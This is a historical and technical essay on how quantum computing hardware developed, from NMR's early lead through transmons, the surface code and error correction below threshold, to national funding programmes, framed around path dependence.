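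Cheap chips also influence which ideas researchers pursue. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that some ideas in machine learning succeed because they suit the available chips and software, rather than because they are better than the alternatives. Her main example was neural networks. Their basic methods existed by the 1980s, but they became dominant only after 2012, when researchers trained them on graphics chips designed for video games. Her argument was historical, and later work has given it some direct support. In 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, the design behind most language models. Mamba matched transformers of similar size but made little use of matrix multiplication, which AI chips do fastest. In 2024 they reworked it to use more, and its core layer ran two to eight times faster. The chips mattered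 a great deal, but the researchers could adapt the idea to suit them.

### What this means for quantum start-ups

In mid-2018 the National Academies found that no virtuous cycle had begun in quantum computing. Companies were investing in the hope of a market that did not exist yet. The National Academies warned that if useful applications needed very large machines, private investment could stop and skilled people could leave, unless governments kept funding the work. Gallium arsenide makers faced a similar problem, but the customers they wanted were already buying silicon.

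Unlike silicon's earlier rivals, quantum computers have an advantage on some problems that grows with the size of the problem. Josephson and gallium arsenide machines would have done the same calculations as silicon a few times faster, and silicon could catch up. Simulating one more qubit on an ordinary computer takes, in general, twice as much memory, so if memory doubles every two years, an ordinary computer can keep up with only one extra qubit every two years. Where the quantum advantage is smaller, silicon's progress could still erase it.

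The stronger competition for any one kind of qubit may come from the other kinds. MacQuarrie and colleagues, two of whom worked for the quantum start-up Photonic, judged in 2020 that the number of firms was still rising and their designs were still competing. They expected standard practices to emerge, followed by fewer new firms and more mergers. A fall in the number of firms would not prove that a dominant design had emerged, since firms can also lose their funding, as the supercomputer makers did. If a design has won, even firms that started with another kind of qubit should be switching to it, whereas if lack of money is the cause, the surviving firms should still be building different kinds of machine.

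## 1994–2004: the first quantum computers and the end of nuclear magnetic resonance's lead

Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), the technique behind hospital MRI scanners, was the leading way to build a quantum computer around 2000. It is not among the six kinds of hardware that lead the field now. This makes it a useful contrast to the QWERTY keyboard layout, which kept an early lead that looked just as slight.

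### Factoring brings in the security agencies

In the early 1990s only a handful of theorists worked on quantum computing, which others often saw as a backwater with no practical use, according to *Peter Shor on the genesis of Shor's algorithm* (Zierler, 2025). In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at AT&T Bell Labs, found a way for a quantum computer to factor large numbers quickly. Much of the world's encryption relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product.

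Shor turned factoring into the problem of finding how often a sequence repeats. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, repeating in a cycle of four. Half of four is two, and 7² is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. When the number to be factored has hundreds of digits, the cycle can be far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can put many powers into one superposition and make them interfere, so that a measurement reveals the length of the cycle, which an ordinary computer then uses to calculate the factors.

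The book chapter *Quantum Computing Applications* opens with a remark that finding an algorithm like Shor's would be a good way of "pumping funding" into quantum computers. The remark evidently predates Shor's discovery. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, began funding the field in the 1990s. MeriTalk reported that NSA research director Gil Herrera traced most of the major advances to this money and said it had supported hundreds if not thousands of doctoral students. Herrera was praising his own agency, but TIME also credits the NSA and the Defense Department with sustaining the field after 1994.

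The Army Research Office ran a programme with the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), which funded research for the US intelligence services. They asked for experiments and theory on how to build a quantum computer and compute with it, and they offered three-year fellowships to American graduate students. The field was still small, as public spending elsewhere shows. In 2000 the national programmes of European countries came to about 10 million euros, and Japan's trade ministry was spending about $8 million a year.

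Governments paid for quantum computers before any existed, and fear for encryption only partly explains why. The historian Susannah Glickman studied the question in her doctoral thesis, and Crease summarises her answer in *Why was so much spent on quantum computers before they even existed?* Advocates reused an argument that had worked for semiconductors, that technology follows a natural course and a country that ignores it endangers its security. They also made extraordinary promises, such as breaking most encryption and solving protein folding. Glickman's model for this process is Moore's law, a forecast that came true because it attracted investment. She also found quantum researchers unusually eager to document their own history, a habit that can hide dead ends.

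### Ions first, then molecules

In the same year as Shor's discovery, Ignacio Cirac and Peter Zoller produced the first detailed plan for quantum hardware, a computer made of trapped ions, after hearing about quantum algorithms at a conference (DiVincenzo 2018, *Looking back at the DiVincenzo criteria*). In 1995 Christopher Monroe, David Wineland and colleagues at a US government laboratory in Colorado used a trapped ion to perform a controlled-NOT gate, which flips one qubit only if another is 1. But no one ran a complete algorithm on ions until 2003 (Jones 2010, *Quantum Computing with NMR*).

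By then NMR had overtaken them. Some atomic nuclei behave like tiny magnets that point either with or against a magnetic field. NMR researchers use those two states as 0 and 1, so a molecule with seven suitable nuclei can serve as a seven-qubit computer. Radio pulses tuned to each nucleus perform single-qubit gates, and interactions between nuclei in the molecule provide two-qubit gates. One molecule gives too weak a signal to detect, so researchers run the same computation in about 10¹⁷ identical molecules in a liquid and read the combined signal.

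Chemists had spent decades refining nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) to work out the structure of molecules, and manufacturers already sold the instruments. Quantum computing with NMR therefore benefited from the technology's use in another market, much as early computer makers benefited from transistors developed for radios. In 1998, researchers used NMR to run a complete quantum algorithm for the first time. Two years later the Oxford physicist Jonathan Jones called it "by far the leading technology" for quantum computation (Jones, in *NMR Quantum Computation*).

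*Experimental realization of Shor's quantum factoring algorithm using nuclear magnetic resonance* reports how Lieven Vandersypen, Isaac Chuang and colleagues used seven nuclei to factor 15 in 2001. Four qubits held the remainders and three held the powers. According to the review *NMR Quantum Information Processing*, the experiment used several hundred radio pulses at seven frequencies. The team had simplified the gate sequence as far as they could, and they thought the experiment was valuable for its methods of control.

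### A signal that halves with every qubit

A computation has to start from a known state, usually with every qubit at 0. In a liquid at room temperature, heat jostles the nuclei so much that those pointing with the magnetic field outnumber those pointing against it by less than one part in 10,000. In 1996 researchers found a way to use this slight excess. They made the sample behave as if most of its molecules were in random states and a small share were in the right starting state. The signals from the random molecules cancel out, leaving only the signal from that small share.

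The share shrinks quickly as the molecule gets bigger, because n qubits have 2ⁿ possible states and the excess spreads out among them. Jones gives the most that anyone can extract:

ε ≈ (hν / kT) × n / 2ⁿ

Here ε is the useful share of the sample, hν is the energy difference between a nucleus's two states, and kT is the typical thermal energy. The factor n / 2ⁿ is one half for a single qubit, about 5% for seven, and about three parts in a hundred million for thirty.

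ARDA's *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap* (2004) gives the minimum number of nuclei needed for a measurement as more than 10¹⁴. A sample of 10¹⁷ molecules therefore has about a thousand times the minimum. The factor n / 2ⁿ falls to a thousandth of its one-qubit value between 14 and 15 qubits, so by this rough calculation the signal becomes too weak to measure at about that size. Jones reported that most estimates of the limit at the time were between 10 and 20 qubits.

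Cooling the sample or strengthening the magnet would help in principle, but at the strongest field then available, the sample would have to be about 0.04 degrees above absolute zero, where it is no longer liquid. At room temperature, the magnet would have to be about 7,000 times stronger. NMR was also slow, running fewer than a thousand gates a second, and molecules offer few nuclei with distinct frequencies.

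The people who built these computers knew all this early. David Cory and colleagues, in *Nuclear magnetic resonance spectroscopy*, ruled out going beyond 8 to 12 nuclei in the foreseeable future. Chuang and colleagues warned in *Experimental realization of a quantum algorithm*, their 1998 report on one of the first such experiments, that more than about 10 qubits would take "creative new approaches". Jones thought the technique was so mature that its limits were clear and experienced users could easily debunk optimistic predictions.

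### Were the qubits entangled?

Entangled qubits have a joint state that cannot be described one qubit at a time, and physicists generally regard entanglement as central to the speed of quantum computers. In 1999 Samuel Braunstein and colleagues proved in *Separability of very noisy mixed states and implications for NMR quantum computing* that any state close enough to pure noise is equivalent to a mixture of unentangled states. Every state that NMR researchers had used was that noisy. The states in the seven-qubit record were also that noisy, according to the thesis *NMR Quantum Information Processing with Para-Hydrogen*.

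A mixture of entangled states can have no entanglement. Suppose half the pairs of qubits in a sample are in the entangled state |00⟩ + |11⟩ and the other half are in |00⟩ − |11⟩. No measurement on the sample can distinguish it from one in which half the pairs are in the unentangled state |00⟩ and the other half are in |11⟩.

Jones accepted the proof but doubted its importance, because nobody had constructed a classical model that fully described the experiments. Braunstein and colleagues did not claim that NMR could never produce entanglement. The dispute affects how significant NMR's lead was, since its seven qubits may not have been comparable with seven trapped ions. It matters less for why the lead ended, because the signal would have become too weak as qubits were added in any case.

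### Where the people and methods went

Vandersypen moved to silicon, and by 2018 his group was publishing on the coupling between electron spins and photons. Cory expected NMR to continue in solids, where researchers had already aligned the spins of more than 90% of the nuclei in some samples. He set a target of more than 10 qubits in solids by 2012.

Cory also predicted that NMR's control methods would transfer to many other technologies. He was writing about his own field, but the prediction was reasonable, because most qubits respond to timed pulses and suffer from similar errors. One method replaces a single pulse with several whose errors cancel out. Another uses extra pulses to counteract interactions that can't be switched off. NMR groups had also tested error-correcting codes with three and five qubits.

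### DiVincenzo's criteria and the American roadmap

In 1994 the physicist David DiVincenzo, then at IBM, attended a meeting where Cirac and Zoller presented their plan for a quantum computer made with ions. He thought the same idea could work in many kinds of hardware, and he turned it into a list of requirements. The best-known version, in *The Physical Implementation of Quantum Computation* (DiVincenzo, 2000), has five requirements for any quantum computer and two more for machines that exchange qubits. The Army Research Office supported the work.

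| Requirement | Liquid NMR |
|---|---|
| A scalable system of well-understood qubits | Well understood, but limited to about 10 qubits |
| A way to set the qubits to a simple starting state | Only as a small excess over noise |
| Qubits that hold their state much longer than a gate takes | About a second, enough for at most a few hundred two-qubit gates |
| A set of gates that suffices for any computation | Yes |
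| A way to measure particular qubits | Only as an average over the sample |

DiVincenzo recalled in 2018 that he had included the words about scaling and starting states in his list partly as a warning to NMR researchers, and that he himself favoured superconducting circuits and quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons. But the exponential loss of signal was real regardless of his preference, and in 2000 he refused to name a likely winner.

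DiVincenzo first heard the name "DiVincenzo criteria" in 2001, when ARDA commissioned a roadmap for quantum computing. He said the criteria caught on because "government bureaucrats found them a handy way to draw up metrics". A panel of 18 researchers, including DiVincenzo, Cory and Wineland, began work in January 2002, published a first version that December and revised it in April 2004. The panel aimed to make one error-corrected logical qubit from about ten physical qubits by 2007, and to implement a more elaborate code with about 50 by 2012.

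The panel scored seven kinds of hardware: NMR, trapped ions, neutral atoms, atoms coupled to light in a cavity, photons, solid-state devices and superconducting circuits. It did not score an eighth category of unusual ideas, such as electrons floating on liquid helium, because they were too varied. Each of the seven received separate marks for promise and progress. For promise, the panel recorded whether researchers had demonstrated a way to meet each of DiVincenzo's requirements, had only proposed one, or knew of none. For progress, it assessed a series of steps from making a single qubit to running algorithms on several logical qubits.

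The panel scored promise separately from progress, which kept NMR from winning merely because it was ahead. NMR had completed many of the steps, but the panel marked it down on scaling and described it as a place to learn. The panel unanimously agreed that it was "too soon" to pick winners and warned that trying could draw money away from better ideas. David had recommended the same policy of keeping options open. The chip industry's 1992 roadmap, by contrast, had covered only mainstream silicon.

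### Did the scoring favour gates?

The panel's scoring was less open about how a quantum computer should work. Pérez-Delgado and Kok (2009), in *What is a quantum computer, and how do we build one?*, argue that DiVincenzo wrote his criteria for computers that run a sequence of gates, and that the criteria fit other methods badly. An adiabatic computer, for example, starts in a simple state and slowly changes the forces on its qubits until their lowest-energy state encodes the answer. The panel's progress marks depended on two-qubit gates and then on error-corrected ones, so a group building an adiabatic computer would have struggled to earn them.

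The marks could influence funding. Applicants to the Army and ARDA programme had to explain how their work would "conform to or extend beyond" the roadmap and link their milestones to it, according to a June 2004 notice in SAM Daily (2004), which republishes US government announcements. They could still propose something new, but had to justify it by reference to the roadmap. Agencies interested in encryption also had a reason to prefer gates, since Shor had described his algorithm as a sequence of them.

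It is hard to tell how much this mattered. The other methods can solve the same problems as gates without being exponentially slower, so neglecting them would have sacrificed convenience more than capability. In 2010, Thaddeus Ladd and colleagues also reduced the criteria to three: scalability, universal logic and the ability to correct errors. The thesis *Machine learning applications for noisy intermediate-scale quantum computers* (2022) explains that these leave room for other methods. DiVincenzo had welcomed such "heresies" as early as 2001.

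There is little sign that the list shut out hardware options. It included five of today's six leading approaches. The sixth, topological qubits, had no row of its own, but DiVincenzo had written in 2000 that no known physical system clearly had the properties they required.

A larger weakness was that the criteria described parts rather than whole machines. By 2018 DiVincenzo had heard researchers working on ions and on solid-state devices claim to meet all of them, but nobody had a scalable computer. He wrote that assembling the parts was itself a monumental task.

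### Why NMR's lead did not last

NMR never developed the switching costs that the lock-in checklist requires. The panel listed only nine research groups working on it. Their instruments were still useful to chemists, their skills applied to other qubits, and they had no customers who depended on an NMR quantum computer. The agencies were also funding rival approaches, so researchers who left NMR could move to those.

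The barrier was also unusually easy to see. Experience could improve the pulses and the instruments, but no plausible amount of it could offset a signal that nearly halved with each added qubit. Most technical obstacles leave more room for argument. Joseph Logue, for example, had kept IBM's Josephson project going by arguing that nobody could yet tell whether the technology itself was at fault. NMR researchers could hardly make a similar argument for liquid-state NMR, because they had published the limit themselves.

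## 1999–2021: how superconducting circuits and the surface code became the leading combination

In 2001, when researchers used seven nuclei to factor 15, superconducting qubits were two years old and lost their state within billionths of a second. But engineers could redesign them, because a circuit's behaviour depends on the size and shape of its parts, while the properties of a carbon nucleus are fixed. By 2015 the best circuits held a state almost 100,000 times longer than the first one had. Over the same period, theorists developed the surface code, an error-correcting code that suited flat chips.

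### From the charge qubit to the transmon

Nakamura, Pashkin and Tsai made the first superconducting qubit in 1999 at the Japanese electronics company NEC. Their paper, *Coherent control of macroscopic quantum states in a single-Cooper-pair box*, describes an aluminium strip 700 nanometres long, cooled to about 0.03 degrees above absolute zero. Electrons in a superconductor move in pairs, and a pair could enter or leave the strip through a Josephson junction, the kind of thin barrier on which IBM had tried to base a computer. The strip's ordinary charge stood for 0 and one extra pair stood for 1. A voltage pulse made the strip oscillate between the two, and the length of the pulse determined where it stopped. The team could follow the oscillation for about 2 nanoseconds.

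Stray charges in the surrounding material disturbed this "charge qubit" because it stored its state as charge. Other groups built flux qubits, which use currents circulating in opposite directions, and phase qubits, which use a junction carrying a current close to its limit. In *Charge insensitive qubit design derived from the Cooper pair box* (2007), Koch, Yu and colleagues returned to the charge qubit, added a large capacitor and called the result the transmon.

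Two energies determine how the circuit behaves. The charging energy, E_C, is the energy needed to add charge to the strip. The Josephson energy, E_J, reflects how readily pairs cross the junction. The capacitor lowers E_C, raising E_J/E_C from about 1 or less in earlier charge qubits to between several tens and several hundred in transmons.

Koch and colleagues explained the benefit of a higher E_J/E_C by comparing the circuit to a pendulum that obeys the same equations. Stray charge affects the pendulum only when the pendulum makes a full turn over the top. Raising E_J/E_C is like strengthening gravity, which makes full turns exponentially rarer.

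The drawback is that the circuit's energy levels become more evenly spaced. The qubit uses the lowest two of the circuit's many levels. If the step from 0 to 1 is too close in energy to the step from 1 to 2, a pulse meant for one will also drive the other. The relative difference between the steps is about 1/√(8E_J/E_C).

| E_J/E_C | Greatest sensitivity to stray charge, in units of E_C | Difference between the steps |
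|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.073 | 7.9% |
| 50 | 0.00015 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0.000000089 | 3.5% |

Raising a transmon qubit's ratio of Josephson energy to charging energy from 20 to 100 reduces the difference between its energy steps by a little over half and cuts its sensitivity to stray charge about 800,000-fold. It also removes the need to tune each qubit separately against stray charge, which makes larger chips easier to run.

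Experiments confirmed the prediction. *Suppressing Charge Noise Decoherence in Superconducting Charge Qubits* (2007) reports the exponential fall in sensitivity, and *Life after charge noise* (2008) reports that seven transmons held their states for predictable times. This predictability mattered because earlier charge qubits had varied a lot from one device to the next.

By 2019 the transmon was the most widely used qubit for computers that run gates, according to *Superconducting Qubits* (Kjaergaard, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019). Flux qubits survived mainly in machines that compute by slow change instead of gates, such as those of the Canadian company D-Wave. The transmon had become the dominant design, but it did not shut out other superconducting qubits. One rival, fluxonium, uses more junctions and has held its state for over 100 microseconds. *A Three-Layer Architecture for Fault-Tolerant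 Quantum Computing* (2026) calls it an increasingly relevant candidate. A laboratory that moves from transmons to fluxonium can keep its refrigerators and much of its chip-making equipment, so the switching cost is modest.

### A code that works with neighbours only

Error-correcting codes for quantum computers had existed since the mid-1990s, but the early ones did not suit any machine that anyone could build. DiVincenzo (2009) recalled in *Fault tolerant architectures for superconducting qubits* that the threshold, the error rate below which correction helps, was usually estimated at between 0.001% and 0.01%. These estimates were also calculated for machines in which any qubit could interact with any other at any time. When DiVincenzo and colleagues adapted a standard seven-qubit code to a flat grid where only neighbouring qubits could interact, they got a threshold of around 0.001%.

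The surface code had a threshold hundreds of times higher on the same kind of grid. It grew out of a model by the physicist Alexei Kitaev, and other theorists later found a way to run logical gates on a single flat sheet of qubits, with a threshold of 0.75%. DiVincenzo suggested that few people had pursued it earlier because its smallest useful version needed 13 qubits to correct one error, six more than the seven-qubit code, and it did better only at larger sizes. It resembled technology B in Arthur's second example, which looks worse to the first user and better to the hundredth. But theorists could calculate the surface code's later advantage without anyone having to adopt the code first.

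Data qubits hold the information and measuring qubits sit between them, in a chequerboard pattern. Away from the edges, each measuring qubit connects to four data qubits and each data qubit to four measuring qubits. The machine repeats a short cycle:

1. It resets every measuring qubit to a known state.
2. Each measuring qubit interacts with its four neighbours one after another, in a fixed order.
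3. The machine measures the measuring qubits. Each result shows whether a joint property of the four neighbours is even or odd, and nothing about any single neighbour.
4. An ordinary computer compares the results with those of the previous cycle. A change means that something has gone wrong nearby.

Half the checks detect bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, and half detect phase flips, which change the sign between the two parts of a superposition. Measuring one of these properties of a qubit usually destroys the other. The surface code avoids this because a bit-flip check and a phase-flip check always share either two data qubits or none, and when they share two, the disturbances cancel.

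A single bit flip in the middle of the grid changes the results of the two bit-flip checks next to it. A faulty measurement usually changes the result of one check for one cycle. A chain of neighbouring flips changes only the results of the checks at its two ends, so the computer, called the decoder, has to work out which chain most probably joins them.

In a surface code of distance 7, seven data qubits span the grid from one edge to the opposite one. If three of the seven flip, the checks give the same results as if the other four had flipped. The decoder picks the likelier case of three flips and is right. If four flip, it wrongly picks the other three. Its correction then completes a line of flips from edge to edge, which changes the logical qubit without changing any check. A code of distance d therefore needs at least (d + 1)/2 faults to fail, which explains the exponent in the formula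 for the surface code's error rate.

A code of distance d uses d² data qubits and d² − 1 measuring qubits, for a total of 2d² − 1. The measurements leave only one qubit's worth of freedom in the data qubits, and this is the logical qubit.

| Distance | Data qubits | Measuring qubits | Total | Errors it can always correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 17 | 1 |
| 5 | 25 | 24 | 49 | 2 |
| 7 | 49 | 48 | 97 | 3 |

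Estimates of the surface code's error threshold depend on what a simulation assumes about the errors. *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) found values from 0.502% to 1.140% per gate. Fowler, Mariantoni and colleagues (2012), in *Surface codes*, put the threshold at about 1%, compared with about 0.002% for two other codes on a flat grid.

"Surface codes: Towards practical large-scale quantum computation" (2012) estimated that factoring a 2,000-bit number would take 4,000 logical qubits of about 14,500 physical qubits each, or 58 million in all. But the surface code cannot directly perform every gate that a computation needs, and the remaining gates use up specially prepared "magic states". Making enough of these brought the total to about a billion physical qubits running for just over a day. Error rates ten times lower would cut the total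 to about 130 million. Researchers have since found methods that need far fewer qubits, but the estimate gave builders a target for error rates.

### Building chips for the code

The surface code needs connections only between neighbouring qubits, which are easy to make on a flat chip. Longer connections are harder because they have to get past everything in between. From about 2009, researchers began to design chips with the surface code in mind. DiVincenzo, then at IBM, proposed the code as a concrete direction for superconducting hardware and listed parts that laboratories might demonstrate within a couple of years. *Surface code with decoherence* (2012) compared three superconducting chip designs by how well each would run the code.

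The closest partnership was between Austin Fowler, a theorist at the University of Melbourne, and John Martinis, who built superconducting circuits at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They co-wrote the 2012 resource estimate. *Logic gates at the surface code threshold* (Barends, Kelly and colleagues, 2014) described a row of five transmons from Martinis's laboratory. Their two-qubit gates took about 40 nanoseconds and were up to 99.4% accurate, and Fowler verified by simulation that this was good enough to reach the threshold. IARPA, which succeeded ARDA as the research agency for the American intelligence services, funded the work.

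Later in 2014, Google hired Martinis and much of his group, who already had a qubit design, an error-correcting code and a plan for combining them. *State preservation by repetitive error detection in a superconducting quantum circuit* (2014) describes the next step in that plan, a line of nine qubits that corrected only bit flips. This was a one-dimensional test before the two-dimensional grid that the surface code requires.

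IBM was working towards the same code with different wiring. In *Building logical qubits in a superconducting quantum computing system*, Gambetta, Chow and Steffen (2015) wrote that the choice of error-correcting scheme determines the layout of the physical qubits. Their design linked qubits in fours through shared microwave resonators and needed at least five different qubit frequencies to keep gates from interfering. *Scalable quantum circuit and control for a superconducting surface code* (2016) presented a combined design for the chip and its control system. Intel, IARPA and a Dutch research organisation funded that work.

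David's term for this is technical interrelatedness. The layout, frequencies, control electronics and decoder all had to fit the code, and each piece a laboratory finished made the next surface-code chip easier to build. A code with different connections would have needed a new layout and decoder.

In May 2016 IBM also chose to put a five-qubit machine on the internet for anyone to use free of charge, and it released the software kit Qiskit a year later. The machine was far too small to correct errors usefully, but people without a laboratory could now run experiments on superconducting qubits.

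### The 2019 sampling experiment

*Quantum computing at the quantum advantage threshold* (2022) says that observers expected Google's 72-qubit Bristlecone chip of 2018 to run the surface code. Google's best-known result came instead from its Sycamore chip, in a comparison with classical computers. *Google Quantum AI's Quest for Error-Corrected Quantum Computers* (2024) describes Sycamore as a rectangular array of 54 transmons, each with adjustable links to its four nearest neighbours. One qubit failed, leaving 53 qubits and 86 links.

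The team ran a random sequence of gates, read out a string of 53 bits and repeated this about a million times. Some strings are more likely than others, and predicting which is very hard for an ordinary computer. The largest circuit had 1,113 single-qubit gates and 430 two-qubit gates, according to *Superconducting Quantum Computing* (2020). Its predicted fidelity was 0.2%, so roughly one run in 500 was expected to finish without an error.

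Google said its Sycamore chip took 200 seconds to complete a sampling task that would take a leading supercomputer 10,000 years. IBM replied that its own supercomputer could do it in two and a half days with better use of disk storage. Kjaergaard and colleagues put the quantum advantage at anywhere from a thousandfold to a billionfold, matching the two companies' estimates. IBM was closer to the truth. Within about two years, Chinese researchers had produced comparable samples in roughly 15 hours on 512 graphics processors, and in 2024 another Chinese group did so faster than Sycamore had. Quantum chips have also grown, so the contest has moved to larger circuits.

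The task had no practical use, and an ordinary computer could not easily confirm the answers at the largest sizes. IBM (2026) announced in July that it and the University of Chicago had used logical circuits for a computation beyond leading classical methods, and that there were grounds for trusting the result. This addresses the difficulty of checking answers, though IBM is describing its own machine.

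The sampling experiments were of more lasting use to error correction because they showed how errors behave on a large grid. In 2021 a Chinese team ran a 56-qubit version on a 66-qubit chip. *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (2021) reports that performance matched predictions as the number of qubits increased, with few correlated errors. Correlated errors are dangerous for the surface code because one event can cause several faults at once. The team also noted that the layout suited the surface code, so a chip built for sampling could be used to test error correction.

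### Below the threshold

Google's first comparison of a distance-5 code with a distance-3 code gave only about equal error rates, as *Surface code scaling on heavy-hex superconducting quantum processors* (2025) recounts. The clear result came in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024), released in August 2024 and published in *Nature* in 2025. On a 105-qubit chip, each increase of two in code distance cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14. The distance-7 code used 97 qubits, plus four more to remove a particular kind of error. Its error rate was 0.143% per cycle, and it kept its state for 291 microseconds, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip.

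The factor of 2.14 is roughly the threshold divided by the physical error rate, so the error rate of Google's qubits was about half the threshold. If the same factor held at every size, an error rate below one in ten billion per cycle would require a code distance of 51, or 5,201 physical qubits for one logical qubit. Halving the physical error rate would double the factor and greatly reduce the number of qubits needed.

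Engineering specific to the code produced part of the gain. Transmons sometimes leak into energy levels above 1, and removing this leakage from the data qubits raised the improvement factor by 35% on a 72-qubit chip. A neural-network decoder gave a slightly higher factor than one that matched up error signals (2.14 against 2.04). The team also decoded a distance-5 code in real time on the 72-qubit chip, keeping pace with its 1.1-microsecond cycle.

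When the team tested a simpler code at sizes up to distance 29, the error rate stopped falling at about one error in ten billion cycles. The team traced this limit to bursts of errors that occurred about once an hour and affected around 30 neighbouring qubits, but it did not know what caused them. Redesigned junctions had apparently fixed the bursts that occurred on an earlier chip every ten seconds or so.

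Storing a state is easier than computing with it. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) describes a 107-qubit chip that merged, split and moved distance-3 patches of surface code to carry out logical gates. The work, from the University of Science and Technology of China, appeared in *Science* on 4 December 2026. 周 and 汪 (2026) report for Xinhua, in *我国学者在量子纠错领域取得关键突破*, that the team completed the set of Clifford gates, which a full quantum computer must supplement with magic states. After moving a logical state across the chip, the team recovered it with a fidelity of 0.84 to 0.91. That is far too low for long computations, but distance 3 is the smallest version of the code.

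IBM's chips have caught up on storage. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) found that errors fell as the code distance increased on selected patches of IBM's Nighthawk, whose qubits form a square grid. But Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, reports a record-low failure rate of 0.0005% on Helios, Quantinuum's trapped-ion machine. Failure rates for different codes and machines are hard to compare directly, but superconducting circuits no longer lead on every measure.

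### How strong were the feedbacks?

The evidence is best for the feedback between chip layout and code. The design papers of 2009 to 2016 show researchers choosing layouts to suit the surface code, and Google measured how much its code-specific improvements helped. Some of that work would still be useful with a different code. Removing leakage, for example, helps any code that runs on transmons.

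Chip-making tools gave superconducting circuits an advantage, but not at first through increasing returns. Kjaergaard and colleagues point out that makers use materials and methods compatible with ordinary silicon manufacture. Sales of ordinary chips had paid for those methods, so their quality did not depend on anyone building a quantum computer. Silicon spin qubits use them too. Increasing returns begin when a company builds its own production line, as the start-up Rigetti has done in California, where Becker found the clean room next to the refrigerators. That investment is hard to recover if another kind of qubit wins.

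The evidence on trained staff consists of individual careers. Jay Gambetta, who helped invent the transmon at Yale in 2007, was designing surface-code chips with transmons at IBM by 2015. Martinis's group moved to Google together and took its methods with it. These moves show how skills spread within superconducting computing, but we would need figures on how many people trained in each field and where they went to show that the moves held other approaches back.

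The claim about suppliers is plausible but has the least support. Superconducting chips need special refrigerators, microwave wiring, and amplifiers that work in the cold. Orders from Google and IBM could have made all of this equipment cheaper and better, but we would need prices and sales over time to test that. Silicon qubits, a rival technology, use the same class of refrigerator, so they would share the benefit.

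Free access attracted research. The 2025 study of surface-code scaling adapted the code to IBM chips on which each qubit has at most three neighbours, instead of the four the standard version needs. The 2026 Nighthawk study also used a machine IBM offers through the cloud. This resembles Hooker's argument that researchers pursue ideas that suit the hardware they have, but neither study shows that its team would otherwise have worked on ions or atoms.

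*Towards Supporting Quantum Grassroots Organizations in ASEAN* (2026) makes the broader claim that attention to superconducting machines will bring them more money and research while ions and photons fall behind. It lists quantum funding in five Southeast Asian countries but does not divide the money by type of hardware. Neutral atoms also rose from obscurity to the front of the field while superconducting circuits got most of the attention, which is hard to reconcile with a strong effect of this kind.

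### Did the combination win on merit?

Much of this history fits a simpler explanation than path dependence. Superconducting gates are fast, engineers could make the circuits with established methods, and the surface code tolerated much higher error rates than other codes for a flat grid. Barends and colleagues made this case in 2014, calling the surface code "a natural choice" for these circuits. Their two-qubit gates were about as accurate as those they listed for trapped ions (99.3%) and NMR (99.5%), so accuracy was not the reason for choosing superconducting circuits.

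The order of events supports the argument that researchers chose the surface code on its merits. They turned to it between 2009 and 2012, when hardly anyone had built anything for it, so sunk costs cannot explain the choice. Groups in the United States, the Netherlands and China then adopted it. Their agreement is weaker evidence of its merits than independent choices would be, because they were reading the same papers and IARPA supported both the Santa Barbara and the Dutch work.

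A rival to the surface code within superconducting hardware makes the case less clear-cut. Some laboratories store a logical qubit in microwaves inside a resonator, which needs far fewer parts than a grid of transmons. By 2019 one such qubit had already held information longer than any of its components could, according to Kjaergaard and colleagues, while Google's surface code did so only in 2024. The surface code had a clearer route to very low error rates, since a builder could keep enlarging the grid. But resonator codes never had a programme on the scale of Google's, so nobody knows how far the same effort would have taken them, a difficulty that also arises with light water reactors.

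The surface code's merit also depends on the chip, because codes that use longer connections need fewer physical qubits. *A Three-Layer Architecture for Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing* calls the surface code the "natural architectural baseline" for superconducting machines, but also describes a tension between keeping connections short and using fewer qubits. Builders can resolve this tension by adding longer connections to the chip, as IBM has since set out to do.

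## 2014–2026: public money, investors and the kinds of company they produced

Much of the American money for early quantum computing came from defence and intelligence agencies. From 2014, governments added civilian programmes meant to turn the research into an industry, and private investors put billions of dollars into start-ups. Whoever pays for a young technology can affect which version of it survives, as Rickover's naval reactor programme did when it ordered water-cooled reactors before there was a civilian market.

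### What the national programmes built on

| Programme | Start | Money announced | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's National Quantum Technologies Programme | 2014 | £270 million over five years | Sensing, imaging, computing and communication |
| EU Quantum Flagship | 2018 | €1 billion over ten years | Communication, computing, simulation, sensing and basic science |
| US National Quantum Initiative | 2018 | Up to about $1.3 billion over five years | Research centres, measurement and training |
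| China's landmark projects | 2016–17 | No published total | Communication |

These sums are hard to compare. The American figure was a ceiling on spending that Congress still had to approve each year, and it left out military research. EU member states spent their own money on top of the Flagship. Analysts often quote about $15 billion for China, but China has not published a budget to confirm it.

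Britain spent £120 million on four university hubs, which it chose by competition. Birmingham led the work on sensing, Glasgow on imaging, Oxford on computing and York on communication. Oxford's hub chose trapped ions, on which the university already had one of the world's leading research groups. A competition like this favours existing strengths, because the judges look at what applicants have already done.

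The American initiative worked similarly. The Department of Energy divided $625 million among five centres, each led by a national laboratory. Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, based its centre on the superconducting cavities it had developed for accelerators. The EU spread its first €132 million across 20 projects and backed two kinds of gate-based computer, one using trapped ions and the other superconducting circuits.

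China initially focused on quantum communication, where the University of Science and Technology of China had a strong group. It launched a quantum communication satellite in 2016 and opened a 2,000-kilometre link between Beijing and Shanghai in 2017. This early focus did not prevent progress in quantum computing. The same university built a 66-qubit superconducting chip in 2021 and a 107-qubit chip that ran logical gates in 2026.

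Countries mostly funded what their laboratories already did well, which is a mild form of path dependence within each country. But their strengths differed, so the field as a whole stayed varied.

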